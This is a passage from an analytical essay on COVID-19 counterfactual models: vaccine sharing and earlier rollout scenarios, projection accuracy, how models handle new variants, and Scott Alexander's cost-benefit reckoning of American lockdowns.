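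(The campaign group Public Citizen also published a figure of 1.3 million, but for a different question. Public Citizen's *Equitable Global mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine Access Could Save Over A Million Lives* estimates the future deaths averted if everyone in low-income and lower-middle-income countries received two mRNA doses at once.)

Moore and colleagues then let countries that give doses away tighten restrictions when infections rise and loosen them when infections fall. Deaths worldwide drop from 133 per 100,000 people to 84, compared with about 115 without these adjustments, partly because fewer infections mean fewer new variants in this model. The Edge Markets, citing Nature, puts the lives saved at up to 3.8 million. About two-thirds of the reduction in deaths therefore depends on rich countries keeping restrictions for longer.

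Not all of the 3.8 million prevented deaths can be credited to sharing, because slower reopening in rich countries would have prevented some even if those countries had kept all their doses. Separating the two effects would require a model run with slower reopening and no sharing. This reopening response is also the least certain part of the model, and the researchers call its extent "highly speculative". Halving its strength changes the estimated reduction in infections only from 40% to 33%. But an earlier version of the paper, *The impacts of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022), put the reduction in deaths at 63% with the response, compared with 37% in the published version. Without the response, the estimate rose only from 11% to 13% between versions.

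Moore and colleagues conclude that distributing vaccines according to need would benefit everyone. Their results support this for many rich countries only if those countries accept longer restrictions, and the model does not count the harms of restrictions. If restrictions stay the same, distributing vaccines this way increases total deaths in rich countries.

### Earlier vaccination in Brazil and New South Wales

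National studies can use better data on age and timing, and two of them show how much the benefit of vaccinating earlier depends on when the virus arrived. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* (Ferreira, Marquitti and colleagues, 2022) studied Brazilians over 60 between January and August 2021. The study compared their deaths with deaths among people in their twenties, most of whom were still unvaccinated. As coverage among older people rose, their deaths fell relative to those of the young, and the study used this change to estimate the vaccines' effect.

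| Rollout in Brazil | Deaths averted among over-60s (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Actual | 58,644 (53,785–63,952) |
| Four weeks faster | 81,569 (74,262–89,162) |
| Eight weeks faster | 105,532 (94,728–116,809) |

The eight-week scenario saves about 47,000 more lives than the actual rollout, equal to at least a fifth of the deaths in this age group. People in their sixties gain the most, because they were the last of the over-60s to be vaccinated. The estimate includes only direct protection.

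In Ferreira and colleagues' scenario, Brazil still starts vaccinating on 17 January, although they attribute this result to an earlier start. They moved the coverage curve eight weeks earlier and then assigned everything that fell before 17 January to that day, so Brazil begins its campaign with eight weeks of vaccination already complete. At the pace Brazil reached in February and March, eight weeks is about 14 million doses, though the model counts only the second doses given to people over 60.

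Brazil once gave nearly 20 million children an oral polio vaccine in a single day, so delivery on this scale is conceivable. But that doesn't show that Brazil could have had enough COVID-19 doses in January, and nobody can complete a two-dose course in one day. The researchers reply that the scenarios are not unrealistic, because most of the people concerned received a vaccine with only two to four weeks between doses. Yet half of the over-80s still lacked a second dose at the end of March. The researchers also assumed that Brazil would keep its slow pace after the first day, although it had vaccinated 89 million people against flu in 2010. A faster campaign after January seems more plausible than the sudden start they modelled, and it might have saved a similar number of people.

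Lin, Demirhan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns*, asked what would have happened in New South Wales if everyone over 50 had been fully vaccinated by 28 July 2021. They took the weekly death rate for each vaccination status and applied the two-dose rate to everyone who had not yet had a booster:

deaths = sum over weeks of (two-dose death rate × people without a booster + booster death rate × people with a booster)

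This gave 930 fewer deaths out of 3,495 between August 2021 and July 2022. But people vaccinated by July would have had less protection left when Omicron arrived in November. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 440 fewer deaths, or 13%. The 80% interval was 10 to 890, so a 95% interval would probably include zero.

The benefit is small because New South Wales had fewer than 60 COVID-19 deaths by the end of May 2021 and had fully vaccinated 93% of its over-50s by the time Omicron arrived. About 360 of the 440 deaths would have been averted during the Delta outbreak before December. In Brazil, by contrast, a severe wave struck during the first weeks of the campaign, so vaccinating people a month or two sooner would have protected many before they caught the virus.

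The formula moves the first two doses to July but leaves boosters on their actual schedule, which began in November. A government that had finished its main campaign in July might have started boosters sooner, so less protection would have been lost before Omicron. Watson's and Gozzi's simulations, by contrast, end before Omicron could cause many deaths, so any protection lost by then cannot count against early vaccination in their results.

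The 28 July date would have been hard to meet. Australia opened vaccination to the over-50s only on 3 May, and about 20% of those in New South Wales were fully vaccinated by 22 July. The state then took four months to go from 20% to 93%. At that pace, a campaign for all over-50s starting in late February could have come close to finishing by the end of July, but only with enough doses from the first week. Full coverage would also have required everyone to accept vaccination.

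### Whether the doses existed

By October 2021, WHO's leaders thought the world had enough vaccine for the 40% target. "This is not a supply problem. It is an allocation problem," its director-general said (WHO, *COVID-19 Virtual Press conference transcript*, 2021). Countries had given almost 6.5 billion doses, and factories were making nearly 1.5 billion a month. Watson's coverage figures imply that meeting the 40% target everywhere would have required about 1.4 billion extra doses, roughly one month's production, and meeting the 20% target about 200 million.

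Some of these doses could have come from boosters. By 8 December, 4.3% of the world's people had received one, or about 340 million doses. That would have been more than enough for the 20% target, but only a quarter of what the 40% target needed. Giving up boosters would also have done harm, since Lin and colleagues estimate that they prevented 1,860 deaths in New South Wales alone. Most boosters were given late in 2021, so diverting them could not have protected anyone in the spring.

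Giving all poorer countries the coverage of richer ones would have been much harder. By 1 October 2021, according to Gozzi and colleagues, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given more than one dose per person, compared with about 0.4 in lower-middle-income countries. Bringing every low-income and lower-middle-income country up to one dose per person by then would have taken about 2.6 billion more doses, increasing the world total by 40%. Gozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored limits on global supply, and note that hundreds of millions of doses were wasted over the period. Even without that waste, there would have been far too few doses unless richer countries had vaccinated fewer people or manufacturers had produced more. An earlier start would have been easier to supply because it doesn't increase the total number of doses, but it still requires doses in the winter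 of 2020–21, when they were scarcest.

Even if the world had enough doses, countries might not have been able to use them. WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* lists hesitancy and shortages of storage, trained staff and vaccination centres as obstacles. The United Nations thought the 40% target was within reach only with some $8 billion to distribute doses fairly. *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines* (Yoo, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) found that only 61% of the 1.68 billion doses COVAX had allocated had been distributed by 23 January 2022. Moore and colleagues hold the number of doses at its real level, but they assume that in every country 90% of people over 60 and 80% of younger eligible people would accept a vaccine, and that health services could deliver it.

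| Scenario | Did the doses exist? | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in poorer countries by December 2021 | Yes, late in the year | Each country can protect its high-risk groups |
| 40% in every country by December 2021 | Probably, late in the year | Every country reaches the same minimum |
| American rate in poorer countries | Not for all of them, unless richer countries had fewer | Equal doses per person |
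| American start date | Same total, but needed when supply was scarcest | Nobody waits longer for a first delivery |
| Full sharing from January 2021 | Yes, by assumption | Equal claim for every unvaccinated person |
| Brazil, eight weeks faster | Doubtful for January | None between countries |
| New South Wales over-50s by 28 July | Only with a much earlier supply | None between countries |

### Who should have had them

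The 20% target was originally a rule about priority. According to slides on MEDBOX, people over 65, people with certain chronic illnesses and health workers make up about 20% of the world's population. WHO's *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines through the COVAX Facility* (2020) therefore proposed giving every country doses in proportion to its population until all had enough for 20%, and only then considering how badly each was threatened. But 20% is a world average, so a country with few old people could vaccinate well beyond its high-risk groups, while a country with many might not be able to cover them all.

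Sharing doses by age instead of by population would leave more doses in rich countries, where a larger share of people are old. When Moore and colleagues modelled this with restrictions unchanged, deaths rose by 16% in high-income countries instead of 22%, and fell by 30% in low-income countries instead of 39%. Both rules treat people equally in some sense. Sharing by population gives everyone the same claim to a dose, while sharing by age gives a stronger claim to those more likely to die.

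Efficiency gives little reason to choose between sharing vaccine doses among countries by total population and sharing them by the number of people over 65. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* examined how to divide an initial 2 billion doses and found that these were the most efficient of the simple rules it tested, provided that each country vaccinated its at-risk people first. Sharing by the number of over-65s averted 1.25 deaths per 100 people vaccinated, compared with 1.43 under the best allocation it found.

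Either rule does much better than adding doses to the existing pattern. *Optimizing global COVID-19 vaccine allocation* models 148 countries. In its model, guaranteeing every country at least 20% coverage averts 69,348 deaths, while distributing the same number of extra doses in the existing pattern averts 16,690. Calls to produce more vaccine are therefore not equivalent to calls to share it, even when both involve the same number of doses.

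These rules also don't settle whether a government may serve its own citizens first. A lecture on vaccine nationalism from the University of Oxford (2022) compares this with parenthood. Most people think parents should put their own child's interests ahead of a stranger's, and the question is whether a government's relationship with its citizens justifies something similar. Moore and colleagues modelled degrees of this favouritism by letting countries keep their doses until they had vaccinated everyone over 65, everyone over 40, or every eligible person who would accept a vaccine. Sharing doses once the over-65s were vaccinated still gave large benefits. Waiting until the over-40s were vaccinated lost most of those benefits, because few countries reached that point before mid-2021, and by then the virus had spread widely in many poorer countries. Most of the lives at stake in these scenarios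 therefore depend on whether a government may vaccinate its own 45-year-olds before 70-year-olds abroad.

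## Scenarios overtaken by policy changes and new variants

Modellers also used similar methods to project the months ahead. Unlike with counterfactuals, later events could show whether the assumptions behind these projections had held. A projection can be scored fairly only if they did. If it assumes that 80% of people get vaccinated and only 60% do, the hospital admissions that follow are not evidence for or against the model.

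### Seventy-two places in the autumn of 2020

In *Predicting the unpredictable*, a modelling team revisited projections it had made between June and August 2020 for 72 places around the world. The projections covered diagnosed cases over less than seven weeks, from 15 September to 31 October. One scenario kept each place's existing restrictions, and four others changed them slightly or moderately. The recorded cases fell within the projected bounds in only 27 of the 72 places.

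The team then tested 17 possible predictors of success. The only statistically significant one was whether the modellers had correctly assumed how policy would change. Projections with a correct assumption had 15 times the odds of landing within the bounds (95% interval 2.2 to 209). If 20% of the projections with a wrong assumption had landed within the bounds, an odds ratio of 15 would mean that 79% of those with a correct one did, and the ends of the interval would give 35% and 98%. With 17 predictors and only 27 successes, the team could show that policy assumptions mattered but could not estimate the size of the effect precisely.

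Case numbers may also have influenced policy. If cases rose faster than the model projected, a government might have tightened its rules in response, and the same unexpected rise would have made both the projection and the policy assumption wrong. The team recommends revising projections when policies change and involving policy experts. Revising projections would help in either case, but policy experts could not have foreseen a government's reaction to an outbreak that nobody expected.

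### Fourteen rounds of American projections

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub stated the conditions for its projections in advance. It published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the country and its states, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the nearly 1.8 million resulting projections with what happened.

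Nearly every round had four scenarios, formed by combining two levels of one assumption with two levels of another. A round might combine slow or fast vaccine uptake with strict or loose restrictions, and later rounds often varied the properties of new variants. The organisers usually chose the two levels so that the real value would fall between them. The 14 rounds had 28 such pairs of levels, which the hub calls axes. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of them, and in 14 of those the real value fell between the two levels for most of the period. They lacked the data to check any of the three axes for restrictions, so even afterwards they could not say which assumption about restrictions had come true.

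New variants disrupted the scenarios most. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant before the projections ended, after 22 weeks on average (median 16). The organisers also took an average of five weeks to publish projections once the scenarios were final, and they cancelled one further round because Omicron had emerged in the meantime. The last four rounds included hypothetical variants that escape immunity, and Howerton and colleagues treat those projections as valid throughout. That seems generous, since the assumptions about these variants were among those they could not check. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, the hub later published two-year projections in June 2023.

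To score the projections fairly, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the one or two scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of the original projections. The hub's ensemble, which averages the teams' probability distributions after dropping the highest and lowest values, was more reliable than any single model. Its 95% intervals contained the recorded number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the median single model. The ensemble's coverage was still well short of 95%, even though the researchers chose the scenarios with hindsight.

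The scenarios closest to reality gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons, though they should have done so consistently if the models were sound. Howerton and colleagues conclude that the ensemble was sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios covered most later estimates of how easily Delta spreads, yet the projections missed both the timing and the size of the Delta wave. They suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during a lull in early summer. Projections can therefore fail even when the scenario's assumptions are correct, because a scenario never specifies every factor that affects an epidemic. For the first Omicron wave, the assumptions were accurate and the projections followed the epidemic closely for three months.

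An official choosing between two policies needs to know the difference between two scenarios, at most one of which can come true. Howerton and colleagues did not try to assess such differences. They suggest rerunning old projections with corrected assumptions, which would help separate wrong assumptions from faults in the models. These reruns would still test the models only against what actually happened.

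### Keeping, removing or generating variants

Unanticipated variants overtook half of the hub's rounds within months, and many counterfactuals about the past cover a year or more. Most of these counterfactuals assume that the same variants would have appeared on the same dates.

Some researchers remove the variants from their models instead. *A flexible age-dependent, spatially-stratified predictive model for the spread of COVID-19* does this for Germany and finds a milder third wave, no fourth wave and fewer than 100,000 deaths. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions, weather, vaccination, and variants on COVID-19 transmission* concludes that France could have contained its epidemic earlier without the variants. Such runs help to judge a policy by what its makers could have known at the time. But the German run continues the restrictions of November 2021, when the country was facing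 a Delta wave, and those restrictions would probably have been looser without Delta.

A model can apply one place's mix of variants to another. *Emergence of SARS-CoV-2 Delta Variant and Effect of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions, British Columbia* models British Columbia with either its own or England's share of Delta cases, and with either its own or England's public health measures. This separates the effect of Delta from that of the measures, though a real government might have changed its measures because Delta was spreading.

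In all these studies the variants are a fixed input. To make them a responding variable, the modeller has to let their emergence depend on the number of infections. If each infection has a small chance p of founding a new variant that spreads widely, the chance that none of N infections does so is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one new variant is therefore:

chance of a new variant = 1 − (1 − p)^N

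Suppose that a million people catch the virus without a certain policy and 200,000 with it. At a fatality rate of 0.5%, the policy averts 4,000 deaths. Suppose also that a new variant, if it emerged, would kill another 10,000 people with or without the policy. If the modeller includes the variant in both scenarios or in neither, the estimate stays at 4,000. If the model instead gives each infection some probability of producing the variant, the estimate depends on that probability.

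| Chance p per infection | Chance of a variant without the policy | Chance of a variant with the policy | Average deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | nearly 100% | 86% | 5,350 |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 18% | 8,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 2% | 4,750 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.2% | 4,080 |

If p is high, the variant appears whatever the government does, and if p is very low, it hardly ever appears. The policy has a large effect on whether the variant appears only for values of p in between.

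When p is one in a million, the policy averts 8,500 deaths on average, but no individual pair of histories gives that figure. If the variant arises independently in the two histories, there is a 52% chance that it appears only without the policy, in which case the policy averts 14,000 deaths. There is a 42% chance that it appears in both or in neither, and the policy averts 4,000. In the remaining 7% or so, it appears only with the policy, and 6,000 more people die than without the policy.

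### A number that modellers choose

Modellers have mostly had to pick a value for p. Nande, Levy and Hill (2026), in *Understanding patterns of variant emergence and spread in an ongoing epidemic*, try one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and acknowledge that reducing the whole process to one number is an over-simplification. In the model by Holleran, Martonosi and Veatch (2023), in *International Vaccine Allocation*, a variant that doubles the infection rate appears after unvaccinated people in countries that depend on donated vaccines have been infectious for an average total of 45,000 days, or about 11,500 infections at 3.9 days each. *Pursuing equitable access to vaccines for the next epidemic* (2023) instead uses a threshold, under which a country can produce a variant only if more than 1% of its people are infected for over two weeks. That threshold is 1,000 infections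 on an island of 100,000 people and 10 million in a country of a billion.

By the end of November 2021, WHO had named five variants of concern. About 3.5 billion people, or 44% of the world, had caught the virus by then, according to an estimate that Ioannidis and colleagues cite. That is roughly one variant of concern per 700 million infections. At the lowest rate that Nande and colleagues use, 3.5 billion infections would have produced about 3,500 variants, though many of those would have died out early. Such high rates make sense if a small simulated population stands in for a much larger one, but multiplying them by the number of infections that a real policy prevented would be badly misleading.

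Even the historical average may not apply to a counterfactual history, because some infections are more likely than others to produce variants. *Economic factors promoting vaccine nationalism in the face of viral evolution* (Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that most variant evolution took place during prolonged infections in people with suppressed immune systems, a small minority of cases. If so, N should count those patients instead of everyone infected, and a policy that protected them might prevent more variants than one that halved infections in the general population.

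The value of p also depends on how many people are already immune, since a new variant has to survive its first few infections. In simulations by Nande and colleagues, a variant 50% more transmissible than the original took hold in 73% of runs when 1% of the population had already caught the virus, but in only 30% when 20% had. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of pathogen immune-escape* finds that the potential for variants that escape immunity is instead greatest when immunity is of intermediate strength.

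A policy that lowers N can therefore raise p. Ashby, Smith and Thompson (2022), in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions and the emergence of pathogen variants*, simulated restrictions of different strengths in a population of 100,000. Stronger restrictions usually made a new variant less likely to emerge. But a variant that spread more easily than the original, and could infect few of the people who had recovered from it, was most likely to emerge under restrictions of intermediate strength. Without restrictions, the first wave left too few susceptible people for such a variant to spread. Intermediate restrictions left more people susceptible but still allowed enough infections for the variant to arise. Ashby and colleagues still recommend strong and early restrictions, because nobody can know a variant's properties in advance.

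### Sharing vaccines to prevent variants

A rich country may have a selfish reason to give vaccines away if more infections mean more variants. Moore and colleagues' sharing model includes this effect, and *Vaccine nationalism and the dynamics and control of SARS-CoV-2* (Wagner, Saad-Roy and colleagues, 2021) examines it directly. The paper models two regions, one of which controls the vaccine supply and decides how much to share. In one version of the model, vaccines are the only link between the regions, and in the other, infected people also travel between them. If the virus's estimated rate of adaptation in either region passes a threshold, transmission has some chance of rising in both.

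The two versions differ on how much a region gains by keeping all its vaccines. Wagner and colleagues ran both over five years, with transmission 20% higher in the region that depends on donations. When vaccines are the only link between the regions, the one with the supply does very well by keeping every dose. With travel and variants included, it has many more cases under the same policy than in the simpler version. Sharing equally still slightly increases its cases, while greatly reducing them in the other region.

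The results for variants depend on which infections drive the virus's evolution. If they are mainly in people whose immunity from an earlier infection has faded, more variants emerge when the supplying region keeps its vaccines, because the virus goes on spreading among unvaccinated people in the region that depends on donations. If they are mainly in people whose vaccine protection has faded, and transmission is higher in the recipient region, the fewest variants emerge when the supplying region keeps more of its doses, but the recipient region then has many more severe cases. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about evolution dominates their projections, but conclude that sharing surplus vaccines promptly would probably benefit both regions. The case that sharing would reduce severe infections in the recipient region is much stronger than the case that it would reduce variants.

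Freedman and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, explicitly calculate the chance that a variant emerges. With an R0 of 2, sharing 40% of the vaccines lowers this chance only from 40% to 37%, though it still reduces the number of people who catch the variant if it appears. With an R0 of 1.5, equitable sharing lowers the chance from 18% to 2%, because the vaccines can then bring R below 1 in both countries. Estimates of R0 for the original virus in Europe were mostly 2 or higher, so sharing alone might have prevented few variants, although restrictions could have kept transmission closer to the level in the 1.5 scenario.

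The amount that a self-interested country should share also depends on how much it cares about future infections, and better data on mutation would not settle that. In the same model, a country that discounts future infections by 1% a year does best by sharing about 30% of its vaccines, while one that discounts them by 20% a year does best by keeping them all.

### Variants that arrive from abroad

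Assuming the same variants in every scenario is easier to defend for a country that imports them, as Canada did, and New Zealand is a clear example. In *The impact of Covid-19 vaccination in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Datta, Vattiato and colleagues (2024) compared the country's epidemic from January 2022 to June 2023 with what would have happened under lower vaccination rates. They kept the timing and properties of the variants the same in every run. New Zealand had recorded only about 2.5 confirmed cases per 1,000 people before Omicron began to spread there in January 2022. Omicron had emerged abroad, unaffected by vaccination in New Zealand, and reached the community from infected people in the country's quarantine facilities.

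Datta and colleagues estimate that vaccines saved 6,650 lives (95% interval 4,424 to 10,180) over those 18 months, during which 3,196 people died of COVID-19. Removing the vaccines raises infections in the model from 5.8 million to 7.3 million. At a rate of one major variant per 700 million infections, the extra infections would have had about a 0.2% chance of producing another one, so it is reasonable to ignore that possibility.

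Variants' arrival dates are less certain because they depend on border controls. Omicron entered New Zealand while controls were still in place, but the country then relaxed them. Without vaccination, it might have kept them for longer, which could have delayed the arrival of later forms of Omicron.

The assumption about behaviour is even weaker. Datta and colleagues also kept contact rates at their historical level in the run without vaccines, although hospital patient numbers in that run peak at about seven times the level in the run with vaccines. They acknowledge that people and the government would have reacted, and that their results are not predictions of what would have happened. They argue that the estimate still measures what vaccines contributed, because restrictions would only have delayed infections and most unvaccinated people would eventually have caught the virus. But a delay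 could have saved some of them, since New Zealand made antiviral drugs much more widely available in September 2022, after the first two Omicron waves.

The argument from importation fails for a country where a major variant may have started. Alpha was first found in England, in samples from September 2020. If it arose there, an earlier lockdown in March could have prevented it by changing who infected whom over the following months. Another variant might have appeared instead, at a different time and with different properties. The world as a whole cannot import variants, so Watson and colleagues' decision not to adjust for the virus's evolution is harder to defend than the same decision for New Zealand. Several hundred million extra infections in a world without vaccines could plausibly have produced another major variant, which might have been milder or deadlier than those that appeared.

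## One writer's attempt to decide whether American lockdowns were worth it

To decide whether a policy was worth it, someone has to put lives, illness, lost income and months spent under restrictions on a common scale, which an estimate of deaths averted does not do. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to do this in *Lockdown Effectiveness* (2021), and explained in a follow-up, *Things I Learned Writing The Lockdown Post*, why the result left him uneasy. He gave most of his inputs, so readers can check how changing them affects his conclusion.

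### Stricter states and looser ones

Alexander treats lockdown as a matter of degree. He measures it with an Oxford index that gives governments points for closing schools and workplaces, limiting gatherings, ordering people to stay at home and similar measures. His baseline is a somewhat looser set of restrictions, like those other Western governments had. This avoids the "do-nothing" baselines criticised in *Are We Better-Off?*, a paper on the costs and benefits of Australia's lockdown, but his verdict therefore applies only to the strictness beyond that baseline, not to restrictions as a whole.

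He preferred to compare American states rather than European countries for much the same reason as Macedo and Lee, which was that politics kept the states' strictness fairly stable. The correlation between strictness in May and in January was 0.5 among the states and 0.2 among European countries. States that were stricter on 1 January 2021 had recorded fewer cases since the first wave. A state at the 75th percentile of strictness had about 17.5% fewer cases per million people than one at the 25th. In his conclusions he describes this difference as "about 20% lower death rates", although he had compared recorded cases, which depend on how much each state tested.

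Alexander didn't adjust for other differences between the states. Ruhm (2024), in *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths*, compared them more carefully over July 2020 to June 2022. Ruhm estimated that if every state had adopted rules like those of the ten strictest, the country would have had 10% to 21% fewer excess deaths than the 1.18 million it had. With rules like those of the ten loosest, it would have had 13% to 17% more. Alexander's rough figure therefore holds up fairly well.

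It is less clear that lockdowns reduced deaths. Ruhm found lower mortality in states with mask requirements and vaccine mandates, but almost no link between mortality and closures, stay-at-home orders or limits on gatherings. The Oxford index covers closures but not masks, and strict states tended to have both, so Alexander may have credited closures with lives that masks saved. Ruhm cautions that closures may look ineffective partly because states imposed them when infections were rising.

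Ruhm also found fewer excess deaths in the stricter states in nearly every month from July 2020, whereas Macedo and Lee say that death rates diverged only after vaccines arrived. The two accounts may differ because Ruhm leaves out the spring of 2020, when the stricter states had far more deaths.

### Dollars per healthy year

Economic output fell by 3.94% in the average stricter state and 3.34% in the average looser one. Alexander calculates that if the stricter states had adopted the looser states' rules, the country would have saved $64 billion, but another 50,000 people would have died. The stricter rules therefore cost about $1.3 million per life saved. The US Environmental Protection Agency values a life at $9.1 million when it assesses regulations, so by that standard the stricter rules were well worth the cost.

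Most of the people who died were old, so Alexander also counted quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year of illness counts as less. He took 8 QALYs as the average loss per death. He added about half as much again for non-fatal illness, assuming 50 to 100 cases per death and two completely ruined weeks per case. With an allowance for long COVID, the total came to about 15 QALYs per death:

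cost per QALY = $64 billion ÷ (50,000 × 15) ≈ $85,000

Alexander entered ranges instead of single numbers and got a median cost of $98,000 per QALY, with results from almost nothing to $300,000. Rich countries usually pay between $50,000 and $150,000 for a QALY, so he called the stricter rules neither obviously good nor obviously bad. Counting only deaths, at 8 QALYs each, would raise the cost to $160,000, just above the usual range. But the link between strictness and economic loss is no longer statistically significant once Hawaii is left out, and if there is no real link, the stricter rules saved lives without reducing output.

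The choice between the two scales matters as much as these inputs. The same policy looks excellent if every life is worth $9.1 million and borderline if a life is worth the healthy years it had left. Professional economists have run into the same problem. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* compares six American and British cost-benefit studies. In one British study, by Miles and colleagues, the lockdown failed the cost-benefit test because each life saved cost £454,000 and the study valued a life at £300,000. The same lockdown would have passed easily at the £2 million per life used in another British study.

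In *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, Thunström and colleagues (2020) valued a life at $10 million and found a large net benefit from social distancing in the United States. The benefit disappears if a life is valued below $5.85 million, and they cite a study that adjusted for age and arrived at $4.51 million. The usual American figure of about $11 million mainly reflects what current workers would accept for taking risks at work. According to *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, including the preferences of relatives, children or future generations could change that figure dramatically.

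### Fifty-two months of lockdown for one month of life

The money calculation leaves out what it was like to live under the restrictions. Alexander's second calculation covers this, and he gives its inputs most fully for Sweden. Suppose Sweden had adopted typical European restrictions in the first wave. Ten million people would have spent three months under stricter rules, making 30 million person-months. He assumes that this would have saved 2,500 to 6,000 lives, although elsewhere in the essay he puts the extra deaths at only 1,000 to 3,000. His total of 720,000 healthy months corresponds to 4,000 lives:

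healthy months saved = 4,000 lives × 15 QALYs × 12 months = 720,000

Dividing 30 million by 720,000 gives 42 months of stricter lockdown for each healthy month saved. Alexander got 52, probably because he averaged over ranges. For the United States he got 51, which he called "pretty harsh". His estimate favoured the stricter rules because it allowed for the possibility that they would have saved everyone who died in the looser states. With half the US population, six months of restrictions and the 50,000 lives from his economic calculation, the ratio would be about 110.

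These ratios don't settle whether the stricter rules were worth it, because Alexander never says how much worse a month under them is than a month under the looser ones. If it is only slightly worse, 42 such months may be worth accepting to save a month of life. The policy breaks even when the loss per month, as a share of a healthy month, equals the healthy months saved divided by the months under stricter rules. The table changes one Swedish input at a time.

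| Input changed | Stricter months per healthy month saved | Break-even loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 2.4% |
| 2,500 lives saved instead of 4,000 | 67 | 1.5% |
| 6,000 lives saved | 28 | 3.6% |
| 8 QALYs per death instead of 15 | 78 | 1.3% |
| 30 QALYs per death | 21 | 4.8% |
| Six weeks of stricter rules instead of three months | 21 | 4.8% |

The break-even loss stays between 1.3% and 4.8%. Estimates of the actual loss vary far more, and changing that estimate alone can reverse the result.

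*Pandemic Policy and Life Satisfaction in Europe* (Clark and Lepinteur, 2021) followed about 6,000 people in five countries, including Sweden, through 2020. When the Oxford index rose by 13.3 points, life satisfaction fell by about 0.1 from an average of 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. On 1 April 2020 Sweden scored 59 on the index, Denmark 72 and Britain 80. If a life satisfaction of zero means a life no better than death, Danish rules would have made each month worth about 1.6% less to Swedes, and British rules about 2.5% less. With the other inputs Alexander quotes, the Danish lockdown would have been worth it, but the British one narrowly would not.

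That is too close to support either verdict. The 95% interval for the Danish loss runs from about 0.2% to 3%. The gap in strictness is uncertain too, since Hallberg and colleagues' March scores put Sweden 40 points below Denmark, which would mean a loss of nearly 5%.

A Swiss survey leads to a very different answer. Fink, Förtsch and Felder (2023), in *Subjective burden of government-imposed Covid-19 restrictions in Switzerland*, asked 1,299 people how many months of normal life they would accept in place of 12 months under severe restrictions. On average, respondents valued life under those restrictions at 39% of normal life. Fink and colleagues placed moderate and mild restrictions at equal steps between that value and normal life, so each step lowers the value of a month by about 20% of a normal month. Sweden's score falls in their moderate band and Denmark's in the severe one, a difference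 of one step. That 20% loss is more than eight times the break-even value, so by this measure the lockdown was far from worth it.

The Swiss figure seems too high to use this way. Nearly half the respondents valued a year under severe restrictions at nothing, and the 39% excludes them and those who saw no difference from normal life. Fink and colleagues estimate that Swiss restrictions caused a loss of 5.7 million QALYs in about two years. At 15 QALYs per death, the restrictions would have had to prevent 380,000 deaths to offset that loss, in a country of fewer than nine million people. Even if everyone had caught the virus and 1% had died, fewer than 90,000 people would have died. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* found only small changes in well-being in early German surveys. But a life-satisfaction score may miss losses that people would give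 up a good deal to avoid, so the low estimate isn't reliable either.

Alexander became more confident over time. In *The Other COVID Reckoning* (2025), he wrote that most lockdown-type measures look marginal in economic terms and "utterly fail" once you count their effect on happiness. He may be right, but that conclusion depends on an estimate of the happiness lost per month, and neither of his 2021 posts gives one.

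### "Too multi-dimensional"

In the follow-up, Alexander concludes that the question was "too multi-dimensional". A writer could calculate everything correctly, and someone could still object that none of it mattered because the real issue was something else. He had met the same problem assessing marijuana laws. After weighing addiction, pain relief and arrests, he found that the answer depended almost entirely on whether users drove while intoxicated.

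The writer thought the emotional harm of lockdowns overwhelmed every other consideration. Missing a night at a bar is a small loss, but such losses add up across 300 million people. He admits that he spread the essay over about twenty considerations and played down the importance of this one, partly because it felt "weird and transgressive" to focus on something the authorities weren't discussing. Emotional harm was also much harder to measure than cases or deaths.

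He had trouble with the easier items as well. He found peer-reviewed models by qualified researchers whose results differed by orders of magnitude, and he lacked the mathematics to judge between them. The results differ partly because the models use different baselines, so two very different estimates could both be roughly right. The 3.1 million lives saved in Europe amount to about 8,300 per million people, while Alexander's estimate of 2,500 for Sweden, measured against milder restrictions and a good deal of caution, amounts to 250 per million.

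Alexander passed each researcher's criticisms to the other side until he saw where they disagreed, and occasionally one of them admitted a mistake. He also used very simple models, such as his plot of strictness against cases, because they have few settings to manipulate. That is an advantage, but a simple comparison can still confuse the effect of closures with that of masks.

### Later lockdowns, fear and missing options

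Alexander's first objection to his own calculation is that a lockdown now may replace one later. If three strict months in spring spared Swedes six equally strict weeks in winter, the net burden would halve and the break-even loss would double to 4.8%. If they spared three months, there would be no net burden to weigh against the lives saved. He finds this plausible for Europe, where Sweden began with looser rules than Norway and ended with stricter ones. It is less convincing for the United States, where the looser states mostly stayed looser.

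Fear of infection also causes distress, which a lockdown may relieve. Andrew Gelman, in *Death and Lockdowns* (2021), describes lockdowns as a solution to a coordination problem, and Alexander's household faced such a problem. It tried to isolate two weeks before the official order but failed because one resident's employer still required a daily train journey. For people in that position, an order may be a relief. The evidence on mental health is mixed. *Self-rated health and mental health before and during the early phase* (2026) cites one meta-analysis in which depression and anxiety rose with strictness, and another, covering 33 countries, in which depressive symptoms were lower where governments had acted strictly and promptly. Both findings could be true if speed matters more than strictness.

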